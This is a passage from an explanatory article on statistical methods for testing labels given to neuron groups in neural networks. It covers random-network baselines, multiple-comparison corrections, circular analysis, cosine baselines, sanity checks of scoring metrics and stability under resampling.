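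Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes. The better recent versions target a specific confounder. Mehrafarin and Konstas had to rule out that their probes merely detected a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning, because earlier states led to the right answer more often. They shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

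The same test would work for toxicity. One could shuffle the labels only among comments that contain the same swear words, then train a control probe on the group's activations with the shuffled labels. If the control probe does as well as the real one, the group probably detects swearing. But even a large difference between the probes may not be specific to the group, because a random set of neurons from the same layer might show it too.

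### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. They used the standard analysis of the time, deliberately without correcting for the number of places tested, and found places in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

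The paper proposes a simple test. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. Then repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and count the number k that score at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The added ones keep p from ever being zero. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised networks only in the middle layers. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m. The randomised networks for this task kept the trained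 embeddings, from which a probe could already explain about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% by the end of the randomised layers, and probes on the final trained layers did significantly better than that.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. The probe read an average over all the tokens in a review, and even random layers preserve some information about which words occur, so a probe can classify many reviews correctly by detecting words like "awful". The study used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have found a difference. The test does show that a probe's above-chance accuracy is not evidence that training created a sentiment representation.

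Comparing the trained network with a fully randomised one measures everything that training added, while comparing it with one that keeps the trained embeddings measures what the layers added to them. For neuron groups, the researcher should also repeat the clustering on each randomised network and name the resulting groups with the same procedure, because otherwise the test covers only the last step of the analysis.

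Comparing a label's score with scores from an untrained network doesn't establish whether the label is true. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows this for sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations through a much larger set of mostly inactive units. A language model described these units, and its descriptions scored about as well for randomised versions of Pythia-6.9b as for the trained model. The descriptions may well have been correct in both cases. Units from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and a random network passes on such simple features of the text without having learned anything. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

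Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. Interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a more sensitive score, based on labelled images, that drops to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations.

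### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons* goes further than recommending a baseline. It treats an explanation as an estimate, like an opinion poll's estimate of a party's support, and asks researchers to state three choices: which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

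L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e),

where D measures the error. For a neuron group, the questions could be how active the group is on various inputs, and the allowed explanations could be a list of 40 concepts. The researcher should then report how large the error of the best concept still is, how uncertain the choice is, and whether other concepts do equally well.

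Sometimes more data can't settle the choice between two explanations. In the paper's example, a tiny network has two nodes, A and B, that both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting B to zero changes nothing, so A alone seems to explain the output, but B alone explains it equally well. A different kind of test is needed, such as forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The output then becomes 1, which the explanation "only B matters" fails to predict. Similarly, if toxicity and anger always occur together in a dataset, no score can distinguish the two concept labels, however large the dataset is, and the researcher should report both.

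This position paper states that nobody needs to write out the formalism. Its most useful requirement for naming groups, and its most ordinary, is to report the second-best label.

### Random groups of the same size and layer

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clustering finds better groups than chance. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers by their weights or by the correlations of their activations. Where a cluster spanned several layers, they split it by layer. They then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, using four measures:

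- how much the network's accuracy falls when they remove the group
- how unevenly this loss is spread over the classes, measured as the largest loss for any class minus the smallest
- how strongly a single image, generated for the purpose, can activate the whole group
- how confidently the network assigns that image to a class

For each measure they ranked the real group among its random counterparts and turned the rank into a percentile p, with low values for groups that beat most of the random ones. They combined the percentiles of a network's n groups into a Fisher statistic,

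F = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If clustered groups were no different from random ones, F would average 0.98. Higher values mean that unusually many groups rank near the top. These results are for clusterings of the whole network at once.

| Network and basis of the clustering | Loss of accuracy | Spread over classes | Activation by one image | Confidence in a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
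| Small MLP on digits, weights | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, weights | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, weights | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, activations | 1.89 | 0.63 | 1.82 | 1.07 |

Many clustered groups were unusually important to the network, and a single image could often activate a whole group. But the two measures that involve classes were significant in almost no condition. In VGG-16, removing a group caused damage that was even less class-specific than the damage from removing random neurons. This weakens the case for probe-based labels, because a probe for "dog" in an image classifier predicts one of these classes. A real group can be important and respond to some visual feature even though no class name fits it.

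A high Fisher statistic also doesn't describe the typical group. For the weight-based clusters of VGG on CIFAR-10, F was 1.50 for loss of accuracy, yet disabling a group reduced accuracy on average only about half as much as disabling a random one. Only a few groups were very important. Where the clustering used activations, one should expect a single image to activate the whole group, since the algorithm grouped neurons that vary together, so the same finding is more informative for weight-based clusters.

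Hod and colleagues say that their method isn't designed to identify what a group does. It becomes a test of a label if one replaces their measures with the label's own score. Nineteen random groups are too few for this, because a single group's p-value then can't fall below 0.05. Suppose instead that a researcher draws 999 random groups and 12 of them match toxicity at least as well as group 17 does. Then

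p = (1 + 12) / (999 + 1) = 13/1000 = 0.013.

Random groups can still be too weak a control. Suppose that the correlations between a layer's neurons and toxicity have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the neurons are independent, the average correlation in a random group of 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, because positive and negative values cancel. In a group of 100 near-copies, the correlations are nearly equal and don't cancel. If each is 0.05, which is unremarkable for a single neuron, the group's average is five standard deviations above the mean for random groups. The group would also score well above random groups on many other concepts. Clustering by activations tends to produce such groups, so a fairer control would use 999 groups, each made up of a random neuron and the 99 neurons most similar to it.

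### Correcting for 2,000 comparisons

With 50 groups and 40 concepts there are 2,000 possible labels. If none of them were true, the number that passed at p = 0.013 by chance would still average

2,000 × 0.013 = 26.

A researcher who reported only the best 26 could fill an impressive table. The usual threshold of 0.05 would let through 100.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false label below 5%, each label would need a p-value of at most 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025, which takes at least 39,999 random groups to reach. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some errors and limits their expected share among the accepted labels. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends it for exploratory work because it misses fewer true effects. One sorts the m p-values from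 smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

pᵢ ≤ i · q / m,

and accepts the first i labels, where q is the tolerated share of errors. With 999 random groups the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For m = 2,000 and q = 0.1, at least 20 labels must reach 0.001 before the procedure accepts any of them. This makes sense, since chance alone would produce about two such labels, a tenth of 20.

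A third option suits naming better, because a group usually gets only its best label. The researcher records each random group's highest score on any of the 40 concepts and compares group 17's highest score with these. This includes the search over concepts in the baseline, so only 50 tests remain, one per group. Even the Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/50 = 0.001, which is the smallest p-value that 999 random groups can give. The scores must be comparable across concepts, because otherwise a concept on which every group scores high will determine the baseline for all the others.

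*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a more elaborate correction called knockoffs. Each feature gets an artificial twin that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A probe is fitted to all the features and twins together, and a feature counts as a discovery only if its weight exceeds its twin's by a wide enough margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of 512 features in Pythia-70M passed for the sentiment of film reviews. A feature can also fail for lack of data, so this result doesn't justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

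Knockoffs are a poor choice for naming neurons because they test whether a neuron improves a prediction when all the others are already known. In the two-neuron toxicity example, the neuron that responds only to length improves the prediction, so it could pass. Ten near-copies of a true toxicity neuron could all fail, since each adds almost nothing to the prediction once the other nine are known.

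### Choosing a name and testing it on the same data

Suppose group 17 has no relation to any of the 40 concepts, and a researcher measures its correlation with each of them on 400 inputs. The measured correlations will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 40 will typically be about 0.11, which would have a p-value of about 0.015 if it were the only correlation tested. If the researcher names the group after this concept and then tests the name on the same 400 inputs, the correlation will usually be significant, even though its expected value on new inputs is zero.

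Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then divide the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of these neurons had been quiet by chance in the first measurement, so their activity would have risen even without the manipulation.

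Clustering can also make ordinary significance tests misleading. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that has to divide data with two true groups into three clusters, and so splits one of the true groups in two. The split itself makes the averages of the two parts clearly different, so the difference is significant under an ordinary test. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes the same error in studies of gene activity. Selective inference corrects the p-value by considering only datasets for which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters.

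Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found that the inflated error rate persists even if one dataset defines the clusters and another tests them. New observations have to be assigned to clusters by their own values, which again creates a difference between the clusters. Neuron groups don't have this problem because their members are the same neurons on every dataset, so new inputs provide new measurements of a fixed group.

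Because the clustering never used the concept labels, a researcher can shuffle the labels a thousand times without changing the groups. This gives a valid test of a name chosen in advance, even on the inputs used for clustering. Those inputs can't fairly test whether the neurons in a group respond more alike than others, because the algorithm grouped them for their similar responses. It is safest to cluster on one part of the inputs, choose the names on another, and test them on a third that nobody has looked at.

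### A ranking by cosine always has a top

The 256 value vectors that align best with a toxicity probe exist in every model, including one that has never seen a toxic comment. For N random vectors in d dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is roughly √(2 ln N / d), which gives the 0.15 mentioned earlier for GPT2-medium. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 value vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so

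√(2 × 13.04 / 4,096) ≈ 0.08.

A more exact calculation gives an average of 0.074. The top 256 random vectors would all have cosines above about 0.05. Without this comparison with random vectors, a list of 256 neurons with cosines between 0.05 and 0.08 might look like a discovery.

Real value vectors aren't spread evenly over all directions, and a few coordinates of the residual stream can be much larger than the rest. If the vectors and the probe direction effectively occupied only 400 dimensions, the same formula would give 0.26, and a cosine of 0.2 would be ordinary despite being far above 0.08. The formula can also give too high a value. If neurons seldom write along the low-variance directions that a lightly regularised probe weights heavily, even the largest cosine may be below 0.08.

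The baseline therefore has to come from the model itself. One can shuffle the toxicity labels, train a new probe with the same method on the same layer, record its highest cosine with the model's value vectors, and repeat this a few hundred times. A stricter comparison uses probes for unrelated concepts, such as whether a comment mentions food, because these directions also reflect whatever all concepts in the model have in common. *The Dead Salmons* lists random rotations among its baselines that take little compute. Rotating the probe direction alone would be too lenient here, since it destroys the shared large coordinates that can produce high cosines by accident.

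A test of a whole group would compare its average cosine with that of matched random groups. The average over 100 independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.0016, so nearly any real group will look significant against the theoretical value. For single neurons, the outlier rule that Ball and colleagues used for political parties is a reasonable compromise because it can return an empty list.

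### Scores that reward labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can beat every random baseline and still be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that activates on pets, using six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The paper treats a label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. Recall, the share of activating pictures that the label covers, is 1 for both "animal" and "pet". Precision, the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron, is 1 for both "dog" and "pet". Intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures that are both covered and activating divided by the number that are either or both, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

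The researchers turned this into two tests of the scores themselves. The missing-labels test starts with the correct labels for a neuron's concept and deletes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. For each score, they counted the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this for neurons and probe outputs in eight settings, covering image and language models, and for idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passes if the share is above 90% throughout. The table gives the results for the real models.

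| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
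| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |

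Cosine similarity here compares a neuron's activations with the concept labels over many inputs, and doesn't involve value vectors. AUC is another name for AUROC, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The inverse scores measure how well the neuron predicts the concept, rather than how well the concept predicts the neuron. WPMI is a score from an automatic naming method for image models, and its result depends on its settings. "Top-and-random" sampling takes half of the inputs from those that activate the neuron most and the other half at random. Many automatic descriptions of neurons have been scored this way, but this sampling favours labels that are too broad.

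Most failures occur because most neurons rarely activate and most concepts rarely appear. For example, a neuron might match a concept perfectly, with both occurring in one input in a thousand. If half of the concept's labels are missing, the inverse AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975, because the true negatives far outnumber the mislabelled inputs. The correlation, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.71.

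Two of the failing scores are close to what probe studies normally report. Inverse AUC is the AUROC of a probe whose only input is the neuron. The mean activation difference is essentially the Probeless score. This looks awkward for the theoretical case in favour of activation patterns, but the difference of averages fails only at one of two jobs. For a concept that occurs in a share p of the inputs,

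correlation = (difference of averages / standard deviation of the neuron) · √(p(1 − p)).

For a given concept, p (the fraction of inputs that contain it) is the same for every neuron, so the standardised difference ranks neurons exactly as correlation does. For a given neuron, p varies between concepts, and the standardised difference favours rare, narrow ones. Naming a group means choosing between concepts, so it needs correlation's extra factor, which depends on p(1 − p). It also needs a test set in which concepts occur at realistic frequencies. If half of the inputs contain the concept, as in most probe datasets, p(1 − p) is the same for every concept and the factor no longer counteracts the bias towards rare ones.

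Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.09 for rank correlation. They regard their two tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests concern only which inputs activate a neuron, so a label for a neuron's downstream effects needs other evidence.

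Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test groups, but their framework covers any single number that a network computes from its input, so it applies to a group once a researcher reduces the group to one number, such as its average activation. If some members respond with opposite signs, the researcher should first flip them, using other data, or score each member separately and report the distribution. The choice of score matters as much for a group as for one neuron. In the hypothetical "an" group, every input that activates the group is a determiner, so "determiner" has a recall of 1. But its IoU is 0.4/10 = 0.04, while that of "the word 'an'" is 1. Before accepting any name, a researcher could score one broader and one narrower concept in the same way and check that both do worse.

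### Names depend on the list and the dataset

A procedure that picks the best concept from a list can't return one that isn't on it. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that readers treat a short list of candidates as an assumption and not as a finding. A longer list raises the risk of chance matches, but Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this cost grows slowly. If the score is accuracy, then with probability 1 − δ every one of C concepts has a measured score within

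r = √(ln(2C/δ) / (2n))

of its true score, where n is the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 0.019 with 40 concepts and 0.025 with 10,000. The concept that wins on the data is at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. Leaving out the right concept can cost far more than that, so long lists are usually the better choice.

The guarantee depends on the score. For AUROC, r is larger by a factor of 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the frequency of the concept. For a concept that occurs in one input in a thousand, r rises from 0.019 to 0.61, which makes the guarantee useless. Accuracy converged fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but it fails both of the sanity checks above, so even a precise measurement of it reveals little about the label.

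To test how stable a name is, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and name the neuron again on each. They then collect names, starting with the most frequent, until these cover at least 95 of the 100 results. If a neuron is named "pet" 60 times and "dog" 36 times, its label is the set {pet, dog}. Unlike a single name, the set shows how uncertain the naming is, and it can be computed with any naming method. Their proof that the set probably contains the right concept treats the 100 datasets as independent, although they all come from the same data, so the stated probability is at best approximate. The proof also assumes that the right concept is among the candidate names.

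Resampling can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole dataset. Yan and colleagues mention a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect clouded lungs but responds to markings from a particular hospital. If that hospital supplied most of the X-rays of clouded lungs, the neuron could get the same wrong label in all 100 resampled datasets. Detecting the error would require X-rays from other hospitals.

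A neuron's label also depends on which of its activations are examined. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found the best logical combination of concepts for each range. Neuron 368 of an image classifier matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. In untrained networks, the procedure repeatedly gave a few combinations, such as "black or blue or grey", which La Rosa and colleagues call default labels. In the trained ResNet18, 93% of the lowest activation ranges also got default labels. Researchers who label groups with probes can check for default labels by first labelling a thousand matched random groups. If 300 of those are labelled "noun", "noun" is a poor label for group 17 even if that label scores high.

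### Repeating the clustering as well as the naming

Yan and colleagues hold the neuron fixed and vary the data. A group's members can also change with the data, so a fair test has to repeat both the clustering and the labeling. Each time, the researcher draws new inputs, clusters the neurons again, finds the new group most similar to group 17, and labels it from scratch. IoU can measure similarity here too. Two random groups of 100 neurons from a layer of 4,096 share 2.4 neurons on average, an IoU of about 0.01. A match threshold of 0.5 is convenient for algorithms that put each neuron in only one group, because at most one new group can exceed it.

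Either a group or its label may fail to reappear when the analysis is repeated. Suppose that group 17 reappears in 90 of 100 repetitions and is labeled "toxicity" in 60 of those. The group is stable, but its label was reproduced in only 60 of the 100 repetitions, and the labels it received the other 30 times it appeared show what it might be instead. In the opposite case, every repetition produces a group labeled "toxicity" but with different neurons each time, so the label doesn't belong to any particular set of neurons. The model may spread the concept over many interchangeable neurons, or the labeling procedure may assign "toxicity" to whichever group fits it best.

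Changing only the algorithm's random starting point is a much weaker test, because every run shares the chance features of the same dataset. Changing the number of groups and grouping neurons by their effects instead of their responses are more demanding tests. Grouping by effects gave largely different groups in the small networks that Lange and colleagues studied. A label that disappears under such a change may still be correct, but it should be reported with the clustering method and the number of groups.
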